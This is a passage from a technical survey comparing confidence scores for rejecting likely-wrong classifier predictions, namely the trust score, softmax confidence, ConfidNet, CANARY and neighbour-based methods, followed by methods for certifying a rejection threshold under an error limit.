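One answer is to use a reject option, which needs only an ordering. Labelled examples can also turn an ordering into probabilities. *A Geometric Method for Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Real-time* (2022) does this for another distance-based score with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. If five test predictions, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With enough examples, a user could see "right 94% of the time" instead of a score of 3. Because that figure is calibrated only on average, it could still include a group of inputs where the classes split 60 to 40.

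Defending the score as a ranking assumes that higher scores go with fewer errors, which Theorem 4 doesn't establish. The theorem separates very low scores from very high ones but doesn't order the predictions within either group. Its premises could all hold even if an input where the classes split 60 to 40 scored 5 and one where they split 99 to 1 scored 3.

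## Tests of the trust score against softmax confidence

Only experiments can show whether predictions with higher trust scores are wrong less often. Jiang and colleagues ran two kinds of test in their 2018 paper. One ranked inputs by a score and measured the classifier's accuracy on those above each percentile. The other measured the share of wrong predictions among the lowest-scoring inputs. In the example from the first section, a threshold rejected 200 of 1,000 inputs, including 80 of the 100 errors. The accuracy on the accepted inputs would be 780/800, or 97.5%, and the share of wrong predictions among the rejected inputs would be 80/200, or 40%.

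The first tests used five small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare methods. Each input was a fairly short list of numbers. The classifiers trained on each dataset were a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a logistic regression (which draws straight boundaries between classes). The trust score did better than the classifier's own confidence on all five datasets and with all three kinds of classifier. Accuracy also generally kept rising as the trust score rose, whereas the most confident predictions weren't always the most accurate.

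The trust score also beat the 1-nn ratio, which ignores the classifier's prediction. So some of the trust score's advantage probably came from checking the prediction, not just from finding inputs that lie between two classes.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a neural network on Digits, a small set of handwritten numerals, and stopped the training at several points to get networks of different accuracy. The trust score beat the network's confidence each time, but by less as the network became more accurate. They concluded that the trust score adds less to a better model. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since no score can raise the accuracy of the accepted predictions by more than two percentage points when the network is already right 98% of the time.

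The Digits result suggests that the trust score's gains on the small datasets may come partly from using classifiers that are too simple for the data. If the true boundary between two classes is curved, a logistic regression will make errors that a comparison with nearby examples can catch but that a more flexible classifier might avoid. A large gain from the trust score could then be a reason to replace the classifier. This can't explain all the gains, since the trust score also helped with random forests and neural networks, which can fit curved boundaries.

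### The first results on images

The larger tests used four image collections, listed here with the network's accuracy on each: MNIST (handwritten digits, 99.07%), SVHN (digits in colour photographs, 95.45%), CIFAR-10 (93.56%) and CIFAR-100 (70.48%). Jiang and colleagues concluded that on data with so many dimensions the trust score "may only provide little or no improvement over the model confidence". They put the CIFAR-100 curves in the appendix and described them as "essentially a negative result".

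The abstract describes the trust score as "consistently outperforming the classifier's confidence score as well as many other baselines", without mentioning images or dimensions. The conclusion limits the claim to "low to mid dimensional datasets", which fits the experiments much better. "Many other baselines" also overstates the comparison, because the experiments section describes only one baseline, the 1-nn ratio, besides the classifier's own confidence.

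The paper presents these comparisons as curves, without a summary number for each score, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were, but later studies measured them.

### True class probability and ConfidNet

In 2019, *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* compared the trust score with softmax confidence and with a new score called ConfidNet. ConfidNet is based on the true class probability, the probability that a network gives to the correct class.

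Suppose a network gives a digit a 0.6 probability of being a nine and a 0.35 probability of being a four. It predicts a nine with a softmax confidence of 0.6. The true class probability is the probability the network gave to the correct class, so it is 0.6 if the digit is a nine and 0.35 if it is a four. It equals the softmax confidence when the prediction is correct and is lower when the prediction is wrong.

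A true class probability above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, because no other class can have a higher probability. With $K$ classes, a value below $1/K$ guarantees a wrong prediction, because the predicted class always has a probability of at least $1/K$. For values in between, the prediction may be correct or wrong. With ten classes, for example, 0.35 might be the largest probability or the second largest.

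*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) uses an estimate of the true class probability as the confidence score in a reject option. Calculating the true class probability of a new input requires its label, so a second network, ConfidNet, estimates it. ConfidNet takes the classifier's features from the layer before the output, passes them through five more layers and produces a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between this number and the true class probability on labelled examples. In a last stage, the researchers also adjust a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers for ConfidNet to use. The classifier itself stays frozen throughout.

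Even a perfectly trained ConfidNet wouldn't always rank predictions in the best order. The output with the lowest squared error is the average true class probability over the possible labels:

$$\sum_k P(k \mid x)\, p_k(x)$$

Here $P(k \mid x)$ is the real probability of class $k$ and $p_k(x)$ is the network's estimate. With two classes, suppose the network gives 0.9 to a class whose real probability is 0.6. The average probability it gives to the true class is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the network instead gives 0.6 to a class whose real probability is 0.9, the average is again 0.58. ConfidNet would score these two predictions the same, although the first is wrong 40% of the time and the second only 10%.

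ConfidNet is also hard to train in practice because it needs examples of errors, and a network makes few errors on its own training data. The CIFAR-100 network was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of held-out ones. Training ConfidNet on held-out images instead generally made the results worse, especially on MNIST. The held-out set was only a tenth of the data, so for an accurate network it contained no more errors than the training set did.

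### Better on one network, worse on most

The main measure in the 2019 comparison was the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. We calculate it by flagging predictions as suspect one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong predictions that have been flagged. Suppose two of ten predictions are wrong, and a score ranks them as the most doubtful and the fourth most doubtful. Precision is 1 when we reach the first error and 2/4 when we reach the second, so the area is about 0.75. On a large dataset, a random score has an area about equal to the error rate, so areas are comparable only between scores for the same network on the same dataset.

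The table gives this area and the error AUROC, both in percent:

| Data and network | Area, softmax confidence | Area, trust score | Error AUROC, softmax confidence | Error AUROC, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small multilayer network | 37.70 | 52.18 | 97.13 | 97.52 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05 | 35.88 | 98.63 | 98.20 |
| SVHN | 48.18 | 43.32 | 93.20 | 92.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 38.10 | 91.53 | 88.47 |
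| CIFAR-100 | 71.99 | 66.82 | 85.67 | 84.17 |
| CamVid | 48.53 | 20.42 | 84.42 | 68.33 |

The trust score was clearly better than softmax confidence only for a simple multilayer network with one hidden layer, tested on MNIST. With a convolutional network on the same images, it was slightly better by one measure and slightly worse by the other. The convolutional result also depends on very few errors, since the similar network that Jiang and colleagues used got only 93 of the 10,000 test images wrong.

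The two MNIST rows fit the Digits result, in which the trust score's advantage shrank as the network improved. But the trust score doesn't always help when the network is inaccurate. The CIFAR-100 network was wrong on about a third of new images, and softmax confidence still ranked its errors better than the trust score did. The 2019 paper suggests that distances become less meaningful when there are many dimensions.

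CamVid isn't a fair test of the trust score. The dataset consists of road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel, so every training pixel is a possible neighbour. To make the search manageable, the researchers kept only a small random sample of the pixels in each image. This can make the distance to the nearest example of a class much larger. Some of the gap may come from this sampling, but the researchers didn't measure how much. Softmax confidence is available for every pixel with almost no extra computation.

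The researchers used Google's code for the trust score, so the numbers describe its second-nearest-example version and not quite the published formula.

ConfidNet beat softmax confidence in all six rows. Its lead in area under the precision-recall curve for errors ranged from 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 to 19.7 with the multilayer MNIST network, but its lead in error AUROC was never more than 0.7 points. The two measures differ so much because errors are rare in most of these tests. Moving a few correct predictions out of the most doubtful group can greatly raise that group's precision while hardly changing the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction that the score ranks in the right order.

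### Six medical datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2022, testing nine scores on six collections of medical images. The scores included softmax confidence, the trust score, ConfidNet and the average of several networks. The collections covered tissue samples, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. They trained the networks five times with different random starting points.

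The tests were designed to distinguish better scores from better classifiers. For example, all the networks were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, because one of the scores needs it. Some earlier studies had compared that score with the softmax confidence of a network trained without dropout, so the training method could have caused part of the difference they found.

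No score was consistently better than softmax confidence, whether measured by error AUROC or by the share of errors the system would still accept if its threshold accepted 80% of the correct predictions. The second measure is closer to how a reject option works. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out the three scores that needed the most extra training, and reached the same conclusion.

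The trust score did well on four of the six datasets but clearly worse than softmax confidence on TissueMNIST (kidney cells) and RSNA Pneumonia (chest X-rays). To find out why, Bernhardt and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the training images' features and found that the classes were less well separated for these two datasets. This is a plausible explanation, because where classes overlap, the closest example can easily belong to the wrong class. But it is based on only two datasets, and reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances.

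The good results also warrant caution. The breast ultrasound collection has only 780 images, a fifth of which were used for testing. At 74% accuracy, the network would have made about 40 errors on the test images, too few to detect a small difference between scores.

ConfidNet no longer led consistently. Bernhardt and colleagues skipped the last training stage, in which ConfidNet gets its own adjusted copy of the feature layers, but in 2019 that stage had added only one or two points to the area for errors. The choice of measure may matter more, because they judged scores mainly by error AUROC, on which ConfidNet's gains had been small from the start.

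### Features from large pretrained networks

Most of the networks in these studies were small by today's standards. A larger network trained on more images might represent classes in a way that makes distances more useful. Direct tests of the trust score on such networks are rare, and the most extensive recent one is *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026).

The researchers used five networks that classify ordinary ImageNet photographs with 80% to 86% accuracy. Three had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The researchers tested each network on 77 sets of images. Of these, 75 contained ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur or other damage, one contained natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, and one contained drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects. They compared 20 scores, including softmax confidence and the trust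 score.

The table shows averages over the 77 sets. A good score has a high error AUROC and a low excess area under the risk-coverage curve. Shin and Kim report the results for ResNet-50 and Swin-B by image type, so those two rows are weighted averages across the types.

| Network | Error AUROC, softmax confidence | Error AUROC, trust score | Excess area, softmax confidence | Excess area, trust score |
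|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.826 | 0.058 | 0.069 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.839 | 0.784 | 0.082 | 0.108 |
| Swin-B | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.074 | 0.067 |

Softmax confidence had a better error AUROC on average for every network. The trust score had a lower (better) excess area than softmax confidence for Swin-B, a slightly higher one for ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4, and a much higher one for ResNet-50. Its excess area on Swin-B was lower for all six types of image that Shin and Kim report separately. For photographs with simulated weather such as fog, the excess area was 0.058 with the trust score and 0.070 with softmax confidence.

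The difference between the two measures is even clearer in the individual results. Five networks and 77 sets give 385 comparisons. The trust score matched or beat softmax confidence in 130 of them by excess area, but in only 17 by error AUROC. So in at least 113 comparisons, it did at least as well by excess area but worse by error AUROC.

Excess area depends more on the top of the ranking, so in those comparisons the trust score probably put fewer errors among its highest-ranked predictions than softmax confidence did, but ordered the rest less well. In such cases, a system that accepts only a small share of predictions might do better with the trust score. One that rejects only the most doubtful 10% would probably do better with softmax confidence.

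The trust score had its lowest error AUROC, 0.420, with ResNet-50 on the especially hard photographs. This was worse than a random score, while softmax confidence had 0.554. An engineer who chose the trust score because of its Swin-B results could get a much worse reject option after switching to another network.

All 385 comparisons use damaged or unusual images, so they don't show which score is better on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In these tests, the trust score remains competitive with newer feature-based scores. On ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4, it had the lowest average excess area of the nine feature-based scores, most of them designed to detect novel inputs. Shin and Kim got better results by combining softmax confidence with a distance.

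### Related scores on ordinary images

Other recent studies test scores that resemble the trust score but leave out part of it. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used the distance from an image's features to the average features of the predicted class. For one network trained once, this distance had an error AUROC of 0.822 on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence.

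Gogulapati notes that this distance is not the trust score. It doesn't include the distance to other classes, so a photograph at the edge of its own class scores poorly even if every other class is much farther away. The trust score could still be high in that case. The result is therefore a reason for caution about simple distances, but only weak evidence about the ratio used in the trust score.

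Softmax confidence has also been hard to beat on unaltered images with scores that don't use distances. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score based on whether a prediction stays the same after six mild changes to the image, such as rotation or blur. Across 201 evaluations, the score was worse on average for every family of models than softmax confidence at finding errors. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its error AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

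*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to written descriptions. It adds image features from a second model to help find wrong predictions, and compares this method with softmax confidence and other scores from CLIP's output. Despite its similar title, the paper doesn't build on the ratio of distances.

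Kaur and colleagues use the trust score itself, but for a different purpose. Their method outputs a set of possible classes for each image, and the set must contain the right class a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. A method can meet that target on average and still miss it badly on images where the classifier is confident and wrong. Using the trust score along with the classifier's confidence made the sets more reliable on such images. This suggests that the trust score contains information that confidence lacks, even where it is worse than confidence at ranking errors. They warn that the method may not help when the trust score is a poor guide to how highly the classifier ranked the right class.

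### Tabular data since 2025

The 2018 paper reported its best results on small tabular datasets, but recent work on such data mostly tests other scores. The closest evidence comes from *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025), which covers 72 public datasets with ten runs on each. Its "classification trust scores" use proximities instead of ordinary distances. Two examples have high proximity if many of a random forest's trees sort them into the same group.

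The study measured accuracy on the accepted predictions, averaged over all rejection rates. One proximity score had the highest average of all the methods, and another also beat the difference between the forest's predicted class probabilities. Scores based on similar examples can therefore still outperform a classifier's own confidence, at least for random forests on tabular data.

Proximities also do not depend on the units of each column, because a decision tree can make a split such as "height above 170 centimetres" equally well in millimetres. Changing the units of one column can completely change a trust score, so the proximity results may be better than the trust score would achieve on the same tables.

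In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) trained many decision trees of similar accuracy on tabular data from the UCI repository. They measured how much the trees disagreed about an input and about slightly altered copies of it. Rejecting the inputs with the most disagreement worked about as well as existing rejection methods. Their comparison included entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, and agreement between models on the original input alone.

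Neither study shows whether the trust score would still beat the confidence of a well-tuned classifier on a table of measurements. An engineer can check this for a particular dataset by computing both scores on the same held-out examples and comparing the error rates at the coverage the system will use. The nearest-neighbour search takes little time on a small table.

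## What distances between features add to softmax confidence

The trust score did best on small tabular datasets with simple classifiers. On large image networks, it was usually somewhat worse than softmax confidence at ranking errors. Three explanations are likely: distances become less informative in high dimensions, a network's features may be unsuitable for measuring distance, and softmax confidence may already contain most of the information in the distances.

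### Distances in many dimensions

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that the nearest and farthest examples can become almost equally distant as the number of dimensions grows. Let $d$ be the distance from a new input to a randomly chosen example. The theorem's condition is that the variation in $d^2$ becomes negligible compared with its average:

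$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d^2)}{(E[d^2])^2} \to 0$$

Then, for a fixed number of examples and any $\epsilon > 0$, the farthest example is almost certain to be at most $1+\epsilon$ times as far away as the nearest.

Independent features meet this condition. If each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it adds 1/6 to $d^2$ on average, and the variations in different features partly cancel out. The standard deviation of $d^2$ is 118% of its average with one feature, 26% with 20 and 2.6% with 2,000. In a simulation with a million examples, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest example was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, about ten times in ten dimensions and four times in twenty.

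A reject option needs only the order of the trust scores, so it can still work when they all lie between 0.99 and 1.01. The ranking suffers when variation in irrelevant features outweighs differences in the relevant ones. Suppose two classes differ by 3 on one feature, and the other features are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The class difference adds 9 to the squared distance between inputs from different classes. With 10 noisy features, chance variation in the squared distance is also about 9. With 500, it is about 63, so the class difference hardly affects which examples are closest.

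The theorem has exceptions. When Beyer and colleagues placed their simulated points on a two-dimensional plane, the contrast between near and far points stayed about the same however many coordinates described each point. Distances also remain useful when the examples form tight clusters and the new input falls inside one. Training a network tends to group images by class, so its features may well meet the second exception, at least for inputs like its training data.

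The number of dimensions also can't explain some results on large networks. ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 are both vision transformers that represent an image with 768 features. On the 77 sets of damaged or unusual photographs that Shin and Kim used, the trust score's average error AUROC was 0.028 lower than softmax confidence's with ViT-B/16, but 0.002 higher with DINOv2.

### Dependence on the features

DINOv2 learned its features without class labels, while ViT-B/16 learned to predict labels. This may be why the trust score did better on DINOv2, although a comparison of two networks can't establish the cause. Results also varied across the five main networks, with the trust score close to softmax confidence on Swin-B and far behind it on ResNet-50.

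In the worst case, a model gives very different inputs nearly the same features, so no distance measure can tell them apart. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, used distances between features to judge generated images. They report a negative result with features from one model, OpenPhenom, and attribute it to this kind of feature collapse.

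Unsuitable features can make the trust score do badly on a particular network. But good features don't guarantee that the score will beat softmax confidence, because the network calculates softmax confidence from them too.

### What the output layer already contains

The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class to get the raw numbers $z_j$. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks after they had stopped making errors on their training data. Across three network designs and seven datasets, the features of each class gathered around their average, and the weights for each class lined up with that average. The networks' decisions approached simply picking the class with the closest average. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse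 Instability* (2026) relies on this link to use the output weights as a stand-in for the positions of the classes.

When the collapse is complete, softmax confidence is itself a comparison of distances. Let $d_i$ be the distance from an input to the average features of class $i$, measured on a suitable scale. If the averages are equally far from the centre and no class has a built-in advantage, then

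$$z_i - z_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_j^2 - d_i^2\right)$$

Suppose there are two classes, and an input is at distance 1 from the predicted class and 3 from the other. The logits differ by (9 − 1)/2 = 4, which gives a softmax confidence of 0.982. The trust score is 3/1 = 3. If the input then moves in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, so that both squared distances grow by 99, the distances become 10 and 10.4. Softmax confidence is still 0.982, because the 99 cancels out, but the trust score falls to 1.04.

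So the two scores mostly give the same information about which class the input is closer to, but they respond differently to a shift away from both classes. Such a shift may indicate a problem, such as damage to the photograph. Complete collapse is an idealization, and new inputs will be more scattered than the training examples, but this difference between the scores also matters in real networks.

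### The CANARY experiments

Shin and Kim directly tested which distances are redundant by varying three choices in a distance-based score: which part of the feature space to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare the input with all training images or only those of the predicted class. The last choice mattered most on ViT-B/16. Using only the predicted class raised the error AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, while the other two choices added 2.1 and 1.5 points.

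Combining each distance with softmax confidence shrank the advantage of using the predicted class to about 0.2 points on every network. Most of the 5.6 points therefore came from information that softmax confidence already contained. The experiment didn't include the trust score's ratio, which compares the predicted class with the nearest other class and so probably overlaps with softmax confidence at least as much.

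For the especially hard photographs, the distance to the predicted class improved on softmax confidence for every network. The distance to all training images helped less, and it made the ranking worse on ViT-B/16.

Shin and Kim used these findings to design CANARY, a score that uses the features $\phi(x)$ from the layer before the output. It takes its examples only from training images that the network classifies correctly.

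The first step removes the directions in which the features vary most, because these mainly separate the classes. If $\mu$ is the average of the features and the columns of $V$ are the 512 main directions of variation, what remains is

$$r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(\phi(x) - \mu)$$

For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the original 768 dimensions. CANARY then computes the distance from $r(x)$ to the 100th-nearest example of the predicted class in this reduced space. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class in ways that softmax confidence largely does not reflect.

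Next, CANARY converts both scores to percentiles so that they can be combined. $s_r$ is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance than the new image, and $s_m$ is the share with a softmax confidence no higher than the new image's. The final score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

For each network, the researchers chose the weight $w$ that gave the best error AUROC on ordinary validation images. This weight was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, 0.80 for ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4.

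Suppose an image has a softmax confidence at the 50th percentile, but only 1% of correctly classified images are farther from their class. With a weight of 0.80, CANARY ranks it the same as an image at a typical distance with a softmax confidence at the 19th percentile. With a weight of 0.95, the equivalent softmax confidence is at the 41st percentile, so even a very unusual distance has a limited effect at that weight.

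Across the 385 test conditions described earlier, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 by excess area and in 379 by error AUROC, and its largest loss in error AUROC was 0.0002. But the gains were small too. The table gives the error AUROC on ordinary photographs and its average over the 77 altered or unusual sets:

| Network | Softmax confidence, ordinary | Softmax confidence, altered | CANARY, altered | Gain |
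|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0088 means that, out of every thousand pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, about nine more are in the right order. For ViT-B/16, the increase is less than one pair per thousand. The largest gain Shin and Kim report for any type of image is 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on renditions such as drawings and sculptures.

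The count of 382 is weaker evidence than it seems. With a weight of 0.95, the ranking stays close to that of softmax confidence, so it can't be much worse. The conditions also overlap heavily, because 75 of the 77 sets contain the same photographs with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths.

The worse softmax confidence ranked errors on ordinary photographs, the more CANARY helped on altered ones. This also held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed in their final training. The version with an error AUROC of 0.8783 on ordinary photographs gained 0.0008, and the one with 0.8651 gained 0.0042. An engineer can therefore estimate CANARY's likely benefit before collecting any altered images.

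CANARY relies mostly on softmax confidence, which also limits how much it can gain. On damaged CIFAR-100 photographs, one network had an excess area of 0.106 with softmax confidence, 0.105 with CANARY and 0.100 with the trust score alone. CANARY can't catch a confident error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

### From counting neighbours to learning their weight

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had looked for extra information in a network's earlier layers. They reasoned that when a network mistakes an image of a four for a nine, the image must start out among the fours and end up among the nines. Its nearest examples may therefore still be fours in earlier layers, even if they are all nines in the last layer.

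Their method finds the 75 nearest training examples at every layer. For each possible class, it counts the neighbours with a different label and adds up the counts from all layers. It then compares this total with the totals for the correct labels of several hundred held-out examples. The class's p-value is the share of those examples whose total is at least as high, as in the conformal method described earlier.

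In a three-layer network, an image has 225 neighbours. If 210 are nines, the total for "nine" is the remaining 15. If 30 of 750 held-out examples have a total of 15 or more, the p-value is 0.04. The method predicts the class with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility.

Unlike the trust score, this method replaces the network's prediction, but this barely changes accuracy. The method scored 99.1% on MNIST, 90.9% on SVHN and 93.6% on traffic signs, compared with 99.2%, 90.6% and 93.4% for the network. On SVHN, credibility ranged from 0 to 1, while softmax confidence was nearly always above 0.8. But this wider spread doesn't show that credibility ranks errors better.

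Papernot and McDaniel give every neighbour and every layer the same weight. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, instead learn how much weight to give the neighbours and how much to give the classifier's output. Their method, Neighborhood Aggregation, finds the $K$ nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance $d$ to a similarity, $e^{-d}$. With three classes and $K = 5$, this produces a list $h$ of 15 similarities. The classifier supplies a list $p$ of three probabilities. A small network combines them:

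$$t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W^\top \sigma([W_h h \,\|\, W_p p])\big)$$

Here $\|$ joins two lists, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the three $W$ matrices contain the learned weights. The confidence score is the entry of $t$ for the predicted class. Training uses labelled validation examples, which the classifier didn't learn from.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on tables for recognizing printed letters, classifying land from satellite measurements and predicting credit-card defaults. The table gives the error AUROC:

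| Data | Classifier | Classifier's confidence | Trust score | Neighborhood Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letters | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Letters | Neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Satellite | Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Satellite | Random forest | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| Satellite | Neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
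| Card defaults | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Card defaults | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| Card defaults | Neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

The trust score beat the classifier's confidence in only three of the nine cases, a much weaker result than in the original 2018 tests on tabular data. Two of the three involved logistic regression, the simplest of the classifiers. The trust score did worst on card defaults, probably because people with similar records often differ in whether they default, so a single nearest neighbour is weak evidence.

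Neighborhood Aggregation beat both scores every time, but it also learned from labelled validation examples. To check whether that explained its lead, Xiong and colleagues trained versions that used only the neighbours or only the classifier's probabilities. The combined version did better than either in almost every comparison across seven tables, so on these problems the neighbours added information that the probabilities lacked.

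Their image results help to explain why studies differ on whether the trust score beats softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10, the trust score had an error AUROC of 0.870 and softmax confidence had 0.837. In the earlier 2019 comparison that introduced ConfidNet, the figures were 0.885 and 0.915. The trust score performed about equally well in both studies, while softmax confidence was much worse in the later one. The MNIST results show the same pattern. Which score does better may therefore depend mostly on how well the particular network's softmax confidence detects errors.

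### When to try a neighbour-based score

A neighbour-based score is easiest to justify on a small table, where it is quick to compute and test. It is most likely to help if the classifier is too simple for the data. If there are labelled examples to spare, it makes sense to test a learned combination as well as the trust score alone.

A distance-based score also suits a classifier that returns only a class, as some commercial services do. The distances would be largely redundant with softmax confidence, but that doesn't matter when the confidence is unavailable. The engineer needs labelled examples and a suitable way to measure distance, which for images could mean comparing features from a separate model.

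An engineer working with a large image network should first check how well softmax confidence ranks errors on held-out images. If it ranks them poorly, a combination like CANARY is worth testing, and the weight that works best on those images shows roughly how much the distance contributes. On ViT-B/16, where the best weight was 0.95, the combination requires storing about 0.6 gigabytes of reference data and raises error AUROC by an average of 0.0008.

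## Choosing a threshold that keeps errors below a limit

A score only ranks predictions, so someone still has to choose the threshold. When the user limits the error rate among accepted predictions, for example to 5%, instead of setting a penalty for rejections, the threshold should give the highest coverage within that limit.

The obvious method uses a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. The engineer lowers the threshold until the error rate among the accepted examples reaches 5%. But the error rate on new inputs can easily be higher than the rate on a limited sample. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, simulated a method of this kind on two-class problems with a 10% limit on each class's error rate. In one set of simulations, at least one true error rate exceeded its limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of repetitions, depending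 on how much the classes overlapped.

### Certifying one threshold

The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv leaves a margin for bad luck. For a given threshold, it counts the accepted calibration examples, $m$, and the errors among them, $k$. It then finds the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a true error rate above $b$ would produce $k$ or fewer errors less than 5% of the time, so $b$ is an upper bound with 95% confidence. The method searches for the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound is below the limit.

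If the accepted examples contain no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with $\delta = 0.05$, $0.99^m$ must be at most 0.05. The smallest $m$ that satisfies this is 299, so the engineer needs 299 accepted examples without an error. At 70% coverage, that takes about 430 labelled examples.

Even then, a good system will often fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 examples without an error. A larger calibration set can allow for a few errors. Allowing one error requires 473 accepted examples, and allowing two requires 628.

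### Trying many thresholds

These numbers apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. An engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the most inclusive one that passes may well pick one that passed by luck. The simplest remedy, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of rules tried. With 315 rules, each bound must hold with $\delta = 0.05/315$, or about 0.00016. The table gives the number of accepted examples needed for 95% confidence overall:

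| Errors among accepted examples | 1% limit, one rule | 5% limit, one rule | 5% limit, 315 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 | 171 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 220 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 263 |

Trying 315 rules instead of one raises the number of error-free examples required from 59 to only 171, because this number grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to test only a few thresholds. They start with the threshold in the middle of the ranking, then try a lower one if the bound is within the limit and a higher one if it isn't. A search through 5,000 examples takes 13 steps, so they divide $\delta$ by 13. In their proof, they treat each threshold as fixed in advance, but every threshold after the first depends on errors already counted in the same examples. A strict Bonferroni correction would divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search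 could reach, which may be in the thousands.

The tests used a stated confidence of 99.9%. With a 1% error limit on CIFAR-10, the method accepted 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, where the network was much less accurate, the method accepted only 21% with a 2% limit. The error rate on the test photographs stayed within the limit in every experiment.

The reported bounds are lower than those the formula gives, though. At the 1% limit on CIFAR-10, the chosen threshold accepted about 3,911 of the 5,000 calibration photographs, with 31 errors. For these counts, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, or 1.3% without the correction for 13 steps, but the paper reports 0.99%. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the thresholds worked on these datasets, but they don't support a confidence of 99.9%.

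*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a way to avoid the correction. The engineer fixes an order for the thresholds in advance, for example from strictest to most lenient, and tests each one at the full $\delta$, stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. If the first threshold tested accepts too few calibration examples, the procedure stops with nothing certified. At a 5% limit, for example, a threshold that accepts only 30 examples fails even if all 30 predictions are correct.

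### A case with few labels

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard study of a single CIFAR-10 network, published in November 2026, also applies this arithmetic to small calibration sets. Its 315 rules combine five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes. The Bonferroni correction is valid because Gogulapati fixed the thresholds in advance using separate images.

One of the scores was the entropy of the network's class probabilities. Another was a fusion, which estimates the probability of an error from softmax confidence, entropy and the feature distance described earlier. The table gives the share of test images that each score's certified threshold accepted at a 5% limit:

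| Calibration images | Entropy | Fusion with feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.84% | nothing certified |
| 500 | 80.56% | 67.67% |
| 1,000 | 84.82% | 80.61% |

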